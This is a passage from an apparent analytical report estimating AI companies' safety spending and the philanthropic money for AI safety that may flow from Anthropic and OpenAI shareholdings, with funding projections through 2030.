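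Security staff protect a company's models from theft. A stolen model could be dangerous, but it is also a trade secret worth billions of dollars, so a company that didn't care about severe risks would still protect it. Some security decisions go beyond ordinary self-interest and have large costs that wouldn't appear in a security budget. For example, Anthropic's prospectus describes a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns. The main cost of such a delay is probably the revenue the company would have earned sooner.

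When comparing the companies' safety spending with Coefficient Giving's, it is most important to count the same kinds of work on both sides. A fair comparison with Coefficient Giving's broad figure would therefore include at least some of the companies' security work, while a comparison with its technical grants would leave that work out.

Two groups have tried to write general rules for a different purpose, which is to slow AI development by limiting the computing that companies spend on making models more capable. Their rules must separate that computing from everything else. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also makes models safer. Under their rule, most preference training would count as capability work.

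In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) also prefer to count borderline work as capability research. They want a definition that companies can't get around by relabeling their projects, and they accept that no definition can measure exactly how much each activity improves capabilities.

Such strict rules make sense for a limit on capability research, where a loophole could defeat the policy. They are less suitable for estimating safety budgets because they would exclude much useful safety work. Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little computing as negligible. That is fine for their purpose, but a budget estimate that did the same would leave out well-paid researchers who mostly think and write.

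### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's computing figures are the most useful disclosure so far. In a sample week, about 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work. For research carried out by AI agents, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the dates as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work.

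The percentages have different denominators, so they can't be added to make 18%. Neither is a share of the company's total computing, because both leave out the computing used to serve customers.

Anthropic calls the figures conservative. Soni reports that if computing advanced safety and capabilities equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. This rule is looser than Dean and Larsen's, since a project that mainly helped safety but also improved the model a little would presumably still count as safety.

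To turn the 6% into dollars, an analyst needs to know how much of the computing bill pays for research. The articles on the prospectus don't give that split. Applying the July percentage to the bill for the first half of 2026 gives these results:

| Research share of the $8.95 billion bill | Safety computing in six months ($ millions) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 54 |
| 25% | 134 |
| 50% | 269 |
| 75% | 403 |

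Anthropic's safety computing would cost less than $32 million a year only if research made up less than 3% of the company's computing bill, which is hard to believe of a company that trains some of the world's most advanced models. If research is at least a quarter of the bill, safety computing costs Anthropic more than $250 million a year, which is more than all the governments covered earlier are likely to spend in 2026.

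This estimate has several weaknesses. One week may not be typical, especially if it included a large training run or a round of safety tests. The bill covers January to June, while the sample is from July. The calculation assumes that safety researchers use chips of average price. Anthropic itself chose the week, decided which work counted as safety and which as capabilities, and did the counting.

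Computing is an incomplete measure of safety spending too. Business Today reports Anthropic's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing. Safety could therefore be a larger share of the research payroll than of research computing. A full estimate would need both parts:

*safety budget = cost of safety staff, without computing + cost of the computing they use*

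A multiplier of around 1.6 is probably better than 2 or 3.3 for the first part, because the higher ratios may already include a lot of computing costs. An analyst who used Redwood's 3.3 and then added the company's computing bill would count some of those costs twice.

Anthropic's percentages may become more reliable, because the company promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to embed independent evaluators who will monitor figures like these. Until they report, the 6% is Anthropic's own unaudited figure for a single week.

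The Indian Express, describing a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that Reuters had seen, reported in September that the company had not disclosed how much it spends on safety research. In the draft, Anthropic warned investors that safety research competes with model development for computing, money and skilled researchers, and that the returns on it are unclear. Reports on the public version from October give new figures for revenue, losses and computing, but none for safety.

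OpenAI was also preparing to go public in September. Its prospectus would make public the audited accounts of a second large AI company, but Anthropic's example suggests those accounts may not include a separate figure for safety.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20%

OpenAI made the most specific promise about safety resources. In July 2023 it announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

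The promise covered a fifth of the computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not a fifth of everything it would use later. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the next year, and doubled its use every year after that. It would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the team's 20 units would be about 1.3% of that total, even if OpenAI kept the promise in full.

OpenAI apparently did not give its Superalignment team the 20% of computing power it had promised. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing several people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

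The evidence comes from a former leader of the team and from anonymous sources, who may not have seen the company's full records. OpenAI could also have used some of the computing power for safety work in other teams. But it had never published how many chips made up the 20%, so outsiders couldn't check how much it delivered.

OpenAI's promise, like a donor's pledge, doesn't belong in a total of spending. Any dollar value would also have been a guess, because it depended on how much computing OpenAI had secured and what it had paid for it.

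### Publications and safety grades

Some people use a company's publications as a proxy for its budget. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke collected 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic blog posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, then had an AI model sort them by title into safety, capabilities and other topics. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic.

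The results for Anthropic are doubtful because, as a reader pointed out, the company posts much of its safety research on a separate website that Finke hadn't searched. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, but are often willing to publish safety work. The safety share of their publications could therefore be much higher than the safety share of their research. DeepMind also publishes a large amount of work on other sciences, which lowers the safety share of its publications.

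Counting publications also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took a large team a year. Finke acknowledges this and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors, which would help but still wouldn't account for computing use or researchers' pay. The trend lines therefore provide some evidence of what companies choose to publish but very little about their budgets.

Finke considers the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better version of his analysis. The index gives companies letter grades in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. These grades are a better guide to how a company behaves, but they can't be converted into dollars. A company could improve its grade by publishing a good safety policy that cost very little to write, or spend $100 million on research and still get a poor grade for governance.

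### What an audit could add

Dean and Larsen describe how an audited disclosure might work. A company would log every task run on its chips, who ran it and what it was for. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the tasks into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The company would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not classed as capability research, so that readers could judge whether the labels were fair.

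One proposal is to include the reports initially in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires from large AI developers, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry more serious legal consequences. This would be much better than figures from a single week that the company chose itself.

But the system may not be precise enough to measure safety spending. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of the company's computing, the error could be as large as the entire safety share. An auditor could still tell whether capability research had fallen from 64% of computing to 20%, which is the kind of change Dean and Larsen want to verify, but detecting a rise in safety research from 4% to 6% would be much harder.

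The reports would also cover only computing. To estimate a company's full safety budget, outsiders would still need to know how many safety staff it has and what they are paid. A company could publish both figures without revealing anything about how it trains its models.

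## From pledged shares to yearly grants

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for safety work directly, and their shares could also increase philanthropic funding for it. At the November 2026 listing price, Anthropic shares promised to charity or set aside for public benefit were worth about $250 billion. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in March. Philanthropic funders committed about half a billion dollars to AI safety in 2025, so giving a fraction of a percent of these holdings to AI safety each year would double that amount.

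Shares become AI safety grants in five steps. Someone has to own the shares, get permission to sell them, transfer them (or the proceeds) to a charity or grantmaking fund, pay out part of the money each year, and choose AI safety over other causes. Ownership, permission and transfer determine when money can start to move. After that, the yearly amount is:

*AI safety grants = number of shares × share price × payout rate × share given to AI safety*

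For Anthropic, the number of pledged shares is known fairly well, and their price changes daily. The payout rate and the fraction that goes to AI safety are mostly guesswork.

### Anthropic's fund, its employees and the company match

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. That day, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), TechCrunch valued the company's charitable commitments at about $156 billion, based on a price of roughly $95 a share. The estimate consists of about $80 billion in the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion in shares that employees have pledged, and $53 billion that the company would add to match those pledges.

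The fund holds 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of the company at the end of June, counting the shares that options and similar awards would create. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes the fund as a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this structure over a charity so that the fund could switch between forms of giving. The structure also keeps the shares under Anthropic's control. Moving shares to a subsidiary isn't a gift to anyone outside the company, so an analyst should record nothing until the fund pays a recipient.

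About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the employee program. The company adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer ones. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged stock probably comes from longer-serving employees. If the match goes to the same recipient as the employee's gift, as is usual, a longer-serving employee who gives $1 million in shares directs $4 million in total.

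Voting power also gives employees a reason to pledge besides charity. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives staff special shares that carry votes on certain matters, and it allocates these shares almost entirely in proportion to what each person has pledged. The size of the pledges is therefore weak evidence of how soon employees want to give the money away.

The table shows how the value of each part, in billions of dollars, depends on the share price. It includes the founders' separate pledge, which TechCrunch left out.

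| | $95 (early trading, 19 November) | $87.64 (close, 23 November) | $83 (listing price) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 80 | 74 | 70 |
| Employees' pledges | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Company match | 53 | 49 | 46 |
| TechCrunch's total | 156 | 144 | 136 |
| Founders' pledge | 128 | 118 | 112 |
| Total with founders | 284 | 262 | 248 |

Even the figures in the last column were soon too high. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below the listing price on 24 November. By then, TechCrunch's total had fallen by at least $20 billion in four trading days.

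The fund could also grow faster than the share price. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the listing price, so the next addition could come at about $124.50 a share. At that price, the fund's existing shares would be worth $105 billion, and the extra 2% would add more than $40 billion. A rise to that price, 42% above the close on 23 November, would roughly double the fund if the board approved the addition.

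The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* puts the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee program at roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares. The share counts behind the table add up to about 18%. The difference may be due to rounding, or TechCrunch may have underestimated the employees' pledges. Each percentage point is worth about $15 billion.

### The founders' pledge

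An Associated Press report carried by KSL values the seven co-founders' promise of 80% of their equity at $112 billion, and the prospectus supports that figure. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or 1.70 billion in all. At $83 a share, 80% of that total is worth $113 billion. The listed holdings include some stock options and, for Dario Amodei, shares he may only have the right to vote, which could explain the small difference.

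Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same promise at $37.8 billion in March, when investors had last valued the company at $380 billion. The promise's value tripled in about eight months, although the founders didn't offer a larger share of their wealth, and it could fall just as quickly.

The founders' pledges are the largest and least certain part of the Anthropic money. They are not legally binding, and Canelakes quotes the prospectus as calling them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not settled the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

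Recipients would face less risk of having to return money than the FTX Future Fund's grantees did. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned Anthropic shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. The main danger for a charity is hiring staff in expectation of a gift that turns out to be small, comes late or never arrives.

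### When the shares can move

Most holders agreed not to sell their shares for up to 180 days after the prospectus of 18 November, or until 17 May 2027. The restriction could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until that spring. The founders' restriction lasts up to a year, but it could end after the third-quarter results, and they may be able to sell some shares after about 180 days. Very little of this money can therefore be granted in 2026, and much of the founders' money will be unavailable for most of 2027.

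Anthropic gave current and former employees one earlier opportunity to sell shares, up to $6 billion in total, in February 2026. Some of them may have donated part of the proceeds, but Transformer reports that buyers had trouble finding employees who wanted to sell, so any donations were probably modest.

Even once the shares can be sold, they may not sell quickly. The fund, the employees' pledges, the match and the founders' pledge together cover about 3 billion shares, three times the 980 million that investors bought in the record-breaking listing. Selling that many within a few months would probably push the price down, while selling them gradually would expose the charities to years of price changes.

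Anthropic pays its match in Class N shares, which carry no ordinary voting rights. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these generally convert to ordinary Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so a charity that receives them should be able to sell them on the stock market.

Many employees will probably give their shares to donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. The donor usually gets the tax deduction when the shares enter the fund, but no law requires the fund to pay out anything in a given year, so it can be a long time before any charity receives money.

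From there, donors may use an intermediary. Coefficient Giving invites people who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, and Transformer expects Longview and Astralis to attract Anthropic employees too. An analyst could then count an employee's gift three times, once each in the company's figures, a donor-advised fund's accounts and Coefficient Giving's grants database.

Funders who expect this money may give more before anyone sells a share. Kaufman has argued that if new donors are about to arrive, a dollar given now is worth more than a dollar given to the same charities later. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that the organization might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to trends in AI wealth. Some of the increase in its 2026 grants may therefore come from anticipating fortunes that their owners can't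 yet give away.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, already owns its shares, so its money doesn't depend on employees or founders keeping a promise. It received a 26% stake when OpenAI reorganized in 2025. Observer put the stake at about $130 billion in March 2026, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. But Ruwitch (2026) reports that OpenAI said that month it was worth $852 billion after a funding round, which would make a 26% stake worth about $222 billion. The foundation's stake is probably worth somewhat less, because new investors' shares reduce everyone else's percentage.

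In October 2025 the foundation pledged $25 billion for health and AI resilience. At $1 billion a year, the minimum it plans to give in 2026, it would take 25 years to fulfill the pledge. That $1 billion is less than 1% of its stake, even at the older valuation.

It would still be an enormous increase from the $7.6 million the foundation disbursed in 2024. About 26% of the 2024 money went to AI safety, almost the same share as Manifund's $250 million estimate implies for 2026. But the 2024 grants are poor evidence for that estimate, because the foundation has since hired new leaders and made health a major focus.

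The foundation has shown that it can make small grants quickly. In 2025, it gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits through a $50 million program for community organizations, an average of about $195,000 each. Giving away $1 billion would take more than 5,000 grants of that size, so the foundation will need much larger grants, many more staff, or both.

### A worked example

If Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund were worth $80 billion and paid out 5% a year, it would give away $4 billion annually. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $200 million a year, about two-fifths of what all philanthropic funders committed to it in 2025.

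A 5% payout is a convenient starting point because American private foundations generally have to distribute about that share of their investment assets each year. The rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's fund, which is a limited liability company and could pay out 1% or 20%. The next table keeps the fund at $80 billion and varies both rates. The results are in millions of dollars a year:

| Payout rate | 1% to AI safety | 5% | 20% | 40% |
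|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| 5% | 40 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| 10% | 80 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,200 |

The largest result is 400 times the smallest. The share price matters much less over the range seen so far. With both rates at 5%, using the close on 23 November lowers the estimate from $200 million to about $186 million, and using the listing price lowers it to $176 million. Learning more about what the donors intend to do would therefore improve an estimate of this kind much more than studying the stock market.

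The example covers only the first year. If the fund sells 5% of its remaining shares every year, it will have about 77% of its original shares left after five years. Its grants will shrink unless the share price rises by a little over 5% a year or the board adds more shares.

In its announcement of the fund, Anthropic also mentions a separate $200 million that it has committed to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labor market. Anthropic made that commitment before it created the fund, so it is not the fund's first grant, and most definitions of AI safety would exclude the work. As of 23 November, Anthropic had not announced when the fund would start paying out money.

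### Which rates are realistic?

Moskovitz and Tuna are probably the best guide to how much committed donors give. Coefficient Giving directed about $800 million on their behalf in 2025, just under 4% of the roughly $21 billion in their foundation and his personal fortune. Its AI grants that year came to $351 million. If the couple funded nearly all of those grants, about 44% of their giving, or 1.7% of their wealth, went to AI safety. The worked example assumes that 0.25% of the fund's value (5% of 5%) goes to AI safety each year.

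New donors may start more slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe," although he expects AI's dangers and promise to make this group feel more urgency. Kumar Garg, president of Renaissance Philanthropy, warned that giving money away well is hard. Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, expects younger donors to give quickly, but his company sells them the accounts. A rate of 1% to 5% seems more likely than 10% in the first few years.

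The share that goes to AI safety will probably differ a lot between the fund and the employees. Anthropic says it keeps its own AI safety research inside the company because that work also has commercial value. It suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people. It also rules out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which excludes some of the policy work that broad counts of AI safety funding include.

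Anthropic's other gifts also suggest that only a small share of the fund will go to AI safety. The company has committed $200 million for labor market effects, $150 million for fellows who help nonprofits use AI, $50 million for Bay Area charities through the San Francisco Foundation, and $40 million for Public First Action. Only the $40 million, 9% of the total, fits a broad definition of AI safety funding. Including the $200 million that Anthropic announced with the Gates Foundation lowers the share to 6%. A reasonable guess for the fund is therefore 5%, though that could be too high.

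Employees have closer ties to the field. Transformer counted nearly 30 who registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Dagens PS cites a Financial Times report that more than 60 current and former employees have pledged to donate at least 10% of their income through Giving What We Can. Sixty people would be about 1% of the company's current staff, but some of them may have joined early and own far more shares than recent hires.

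People interested in effective altruism aren't necessarily interested in AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors gave only about 10% of their money to AI safety in 2019. Charities that work on extreme poverty and animal welfare are also preparing for Anthropic money. The director of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has already met a couple of Anthropic employees.

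If the employees' pledges and the match, worth about $70 billion on 23 November, also paid out 5% a year, and 20% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $700 million a year. That is almost four times what the slightly larger Public Benefit Fund would provide if 5% of its payout went to AI safety. The 20% is a guess between the 10% from 2019 and Moskovitz and Tuna's 44%. Even so, the preferences of a few hundred early employees could easily matter more for AI safety than anything Anthropic's board decides about the fund.

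Their money may not reach every part of the field. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, has written that employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to review the company's safety claims. Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, so an organization such as METR might have to choose between reviewing Anthropic and accepting large gifts of its stock. Few people who made their fortunes at an AI company are likely to fund groups that want to halt AI development, such as PauseAI.

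## Projections through 2030

Projections of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2030 range from about $190 million to more than $10 billion, depending on the method. The lowest projections extrapolate from the yearly totals for 2014 to 2024. Others estimate how much of the wealth that AI founders, their employees and the OpenAI Foundation hold in shares will become grants.

### Extending the trend

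McAleese counted $111 million for 2024 and put the average increase at $13 million a year. Six more increases of that size give about $190 million in 2030. Compounding at 51% a year, the average rate from 2014 to 2024, gives about $1.3 billion.

Both projections for 2030 are already out of date. Funders committed about half a billion dollars in 2025, and even the narrow count for that year, $224 million, exceeded the straight-line projection. Their plans for 2026 total at least $1.5 billion, more than the compound projection.

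Some of the gap comes from the wider definition that Coefficient Giving uses for its own totals, but a consistent definition doesn't make the method reliable. The result depends heavily on which year the analyst starts from and which period supplies the growth rate:

| Starting total | Growth assumed | Period the growth comes from | 2030 ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $111 million in 2024 | $13 million a year | 2014–2024 | 0.19 |
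| $111 million in 2024 | 23% a year | 2019–2024 | 0.39 |
| $111 million in 2024 | 51% a year | 2014–2024 | 1.3 |
| $216 million in 2024 (broad) | 62% a year | 2014–2024 | 3.9 |
| $1.5 billion in 2026 (low estimate) | 51% a year | 2014–2024 | 7.8 |
| $510 million in 2025 (broad) | 82% a year | 2024–2025, five comparable funders | 10.2 |

Funding from the five funders with comparable figures for both years grew 82%. Comparing the $216 million and $510 million totals would exaggerate the growth, because they cover different funders.

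The third and fifth rows use the same growth rate, but starting two years later makes the result six times as large. Extending the latest change would be even less plausible. Commitments roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, and if they tripled every year, they would reach $124 billion in 2030. That is about a fifth of the $617.2 billion Americans gave to charity in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

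A trend line works best when many independent decisions average out, but more than half of this money comes through one organization. Coefficient's own short-range forecast was also wrong. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected giving across all causes to grow by half in 2026 and by half again in 2027, according to an interview described in BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper. That implied about $1.5 billion in 2026, up from a little over $1 billion in 2025, but by September Coefficient was on track for $2 billion.

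Growth at that pace can't continue for long on Moskovitz and Tuna's money alone. Writing for Stanford University's philanthropy center, Stanford PACS, Tuna says the couple is approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. If most of the $2 billion is theirs, they are giving away nearly a tenth of their roughly $21 billion in a year. For Coefficient to keep growing until 2030, either that fortune has to grow or other donors have to give much more.

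### Estimates that start from wealth

The best-known estimate of what new donors might supply is by Nan Ransohoff, who is head of public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, adds up three pools of money and multiplies the total by a payout rate. She calls it "napkin math", and it takes only a few lines:

- OpenAI Foundation: 26% of a company worth $850 billion, or about $220 billion.
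- Anthropic's founders: 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion, or about $90 billion.
- Anthropic's employees: about $60 billion in gifts and company matches, scaled up from an older estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion.

The total is $370 billion, which would produce $37 billion a year at a payout rate of 10%. For her upper figure, she assumes that both companies double in value and donors pay out 15%, which gives $111 billion a year, which she rounds to $100 billion. She places both figures in the near future without giving a year.

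Her asset figures have held up well. The next table compares them, in billions of dollars, with those in a later model by Pierre Chuzeville and with values from the November listing. The last column uses OpenAI's March valuation because OpenAI has no market price.

| Pool | Ransohoff, May | Chuzeville, July | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 221.5 | 222 |
| Anthropic's founders | 90 | 78.3 | 112 |
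| Anthropic's employees, with match | 60 | 10.9 | 66 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Total | 370 | 310.7 | 470 |

Ransohoff overestimated the founders' stake, which was a little over 9% at the listing, and underestimated the company's value, which KSL gives as $1.5 trillion. The second error was larger. She also wrote before Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund. At her 10% rate, the November total would produce $47 billion a year.

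The payout rate is much easier to dispute. Ransohoff considers 10% conservative because foundations pay out 5% to 9% a year on average and donor-advised funds 20% to 25%. *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, by the philanthropy consultancy Geneva Global, predicts rates closer to the low end than the high end because new donors will probably behave much like earlier ones. At the 5% minimum for American private foundations, Ransohoff's $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest pool, planned to give at least $1 billion in 2026, which is less than 0.5% of its stake at the March valuation. The lower estimates are more convincing for the next few years, though the foundation is young and could speed up its giving.

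Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year is the same estimate rounded up. In his interview with Smith, he was describing Ransohoff's scenario, in which donors spend 10% of their assets a year. He compared the sum to four or five Gates Foundations, but noted that it was less than 10% of American philanthropy. Asked how large Coefficient would become, he said it had "basically no idea", because Anthropic's donors are individuals who will make their own choices.

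The $40 billion figure has since appeared in many places, which can make it look better supported than it is. Stan attributes it to Berger, while Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* cites Ransohoff's essay, so a reader could mistake it for two estimates. *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026), from the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, gives a slightly different range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year over the next few years. Fortune also cites a Forbes estimate that a total of roughly $300 billion could flow into philanthropy over several years, though some of it would sit in charitable accounts before reaching anyone.

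These figures cover every cause, including global health, animal welfare and scientific research. If 5% of Ransohoff's $37 billion went to AI safety, the field would receive about $1.9 billion a year. At 20%, it would receive $7.4 billion. At 44%, the share of Moskovitz and Tuna's giving that went to AI in 2025, it would receive about $16 billion. The projection for AI safety therefore depends more on this share than on anything in the napkin math.

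### Chuzeville's model

Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, tries to fill in that missing step with a scenario model, which he warns against treating as a forecast. He starts with the gross assets and estimates when the owners can turn them into cash, how much they will pay out and how much of that will go to what he calls strict AI safety. He then compares the result with how much the field could use. He published the model in July and invited readers to challenge it.

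In the base case, funding grows from $0.22 billion in 2025 to $0.41 billion in 2027. It then jumps to $6.84 billion in 2028, when both main pools become easier to sell, and stays almost flat until 2035. The field's capacity grows more slowly:

| Year | Available funding ($ billions) | What the field can use ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 6.84 | 0.92 |
| 2030 | 6.84 | roughly 2 to 3 |
| 2033 | 6.84 | at least 6.84 |
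| 2035 | 6.84 | 14.86 |

The range for 2030 is an interpolation. Capacity has to grow by about 49% a year to rise from $0.92 billion to $14.86 billion in seven years, which would put it at $2.0 billion in 2030. Chuzeville's total for unspent money suggests somewhat faster growth in the early years. Available funding totals $34.2 billion from 2028 to 2032, and about $20 billion of it goes unused, so the field must use about $14 billion. With steady growth of 49%, it would use only $12 billion.

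The model assumes that the field's capacity to use money will grow at close to 51% a year, the rate at which funding grew from 2014 to 2024. That isn't unreasonable, but it makes the estimate of how much the field can use in 2030 depend on another extrapolation.

Several of the other premises look different a few months later.

Chuzeville's 2025 baseline of $220 million is plausible for a narrow definition or for money spent that year, but commitments under the broad definition were $510 million. He calculates that funding in 2028 will be 31 times his baseline, which is 13 times the broader figure. His projections up to 2027 look less accurate than the baseline. Coefficient's AI commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, most of what the model projects for the whole field in 2027.

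The low baseline probably makes the early capacity figures too low as well. If Coefficient commits $1 billion in both 2026 and 2027, and recipients spend each year's grants over three years, its grants would pay for about $780 million of work in 2027. Other funders would have to add only $140 million for the field to reach $0.92 billion a year earlier than projected. Under a strict definition of AI safety, spending may not reach that level so soon, since technical research made up less than half of Coefficient's AI grants in 2025.

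After the November listing, many of Anthropic's employees can sell or donate their shares from spring 2027, so 2028 is too late a guess for them. It is still a sensible guess for the founders, whose shares stay restricted for longer. The OpenAI Foundation is already making grants without a listing, although a listing would make it easier to sell large amounts of stock.

The base case's $6.84 billion consists of $3.68 billion from the founders and $3.17 billion from the OpenAI Foundation (the sum differs slightly because of rounding). It excludes Anthropic's employees, although the gross assets include them. It also excludes the Public Benefit Fund and existing funders such as Coefficient.

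The model's yearly funding figures imply that the founders give 4.7% of their pledged wealth to AI safety each year and that the OpenAI Foundation gives 1.4% of its stake. Moskovitz and Tuna, who have funded the field for a decade, gave it about 1.7% of their wealth in 2025, so the founders would have to give at almost three times that rate. The foundation's 1.4% would be more than $3 billion a year for AI safety, about three times its minimum target for all causes in 2026.

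Founder ownership is a smaller source of uncertainty. In Chuzeville's sensitivity test, each percentage point of ownership changes yearly funding by about $326 million, which implies that he assumed a stake of about 11%. Using the actual 9% would lower his result by roughly $0.6 billion, but the company's higher value would more than offset this.

A rough recalculation can use the later figures and more cautious rates. It values Anthropic's shares at their close on 23 November and holds the existing funders at the low estimate for 2026. In billions of dollars a year:

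| Source | Base case | Recalculated | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 3.68 | 2.0 | 1.7% of $118 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 3.17 | 0.25 | Manifund's estimate for 2026 |
| Anthropic's employees, with match | 0 | 0.7 | 5% payout, 20% to AI safety |
| Public Benefit Fund | 0 | 0.2 | 5% payout, 5% to AI safety |
| Other funders | 0 | 1.35 | Low estimate for 2026 |
| Total | 6.84 | 4.5 | |

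The recalculated total is about a third lower than Chuzeville's figure and is sensitive to individual assumptions. If the OpenAI Foundation eventually paid out 5% of its stake each year and gave a quarter of that to AI safety, the total would rise to about $7.0 billion. If the founders gave only 0.25% of their pledged wealth to AI safety each year, it would fall to about $2.8 billion. The $7.0 billion total is close to Chuzeville's figure mostly by coincidence, because the money comes from different sources.

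Who supplies the money could matter as much as the total. The founders provide about 61% of the funding in Chuzeville's pessimistic scenario, and the OpenAI Foundation provides about 57% in his optimistic one. The founders' money would probably go through many advisers and funds, while the foundation has its own staff and priorities.

### How much the field can use

Absorptive capacity is the amount a field can spend well in a year, given its people and organizations. People disagree about it partly because they have different kinds of spending in mind.

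The usual argument for a low limit on spending starts with the shortage of grantmakers. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated in March that 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expected this total to pass $1 billion soon and perhaps reach several billion. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* also warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy. Hazell works at Coefficient, which is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and used to employ the author of its article. Both writers know the work well, but they are also trying to recruit people for it.

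Coefficient's 2026 plan comes to about $23 million per grantmaker. At that rate, giving away $6.84 billion a year would take nearly 300 grantmakers. The blog The Counterfactual reports that three investigators on Coefficient's technical team distributed $140 million in a year, or $47 million each. At that rate, it would take about 150. Donors with this much money can hire a few hundred people over several years, although good judgment about technical research is rare.

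More grantmakers won't help if there is too little worth funding. Favaloro, who made technical grants at Open Philanthropy, once acknowledged that his team had been understaffed, but said that when it looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. The Counterfactual goes further. It estimates that a few thousand people work on AI risk and concludes that research can't absorb billions.

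Funding of $6.84 billion a year would be about $2.3 million per person in a field of 3,000. Higher salaries and large computing budgets could use up that much without any new hires, and funding would then grow far more than research. Some of the extra pay would still be useful. The Counterfactual suggests hiring senior researchers away from AI companies, where it says most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. That could enlarge the field and draw people out of work on making AI more capable.

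Recent grant rounds, however, suggest that the field can use more money. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) compares his three rounds as a recommender for SFF. He struggled to find worthy applications in 2021, but there were plenty by 2024 and even more in 2025, many from groups growing beyond what the fund could support. This is good evidence that the field could have used more than SFF's $35 million that year, but little evidence on whether it could use a hundred times as much.

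Funders can also pay for new capacity. Astral Codex Ten reports that Coefficient's Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organization, with more for exceptional teams. Fifty grants of $20 million would total $1 billion. Tsimerman's new institute hopes to have 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, drawing on people who have never worked on AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation is also seeking applicants for more than a dozen program jobs, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 448*, though the examples include disease research and economics as well as verified software.

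On spending outside research, Ransohoff points out that a charitable sector already handling $600 billion a year could absorb another $50 billion without much trouble if the new donors liked what it offered. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the country's 1.8 million nonprofits make new infrastructure unnecessary. That is a fair point about philanthropy in general, but very few of those nonprofits do anything related to AI safety.

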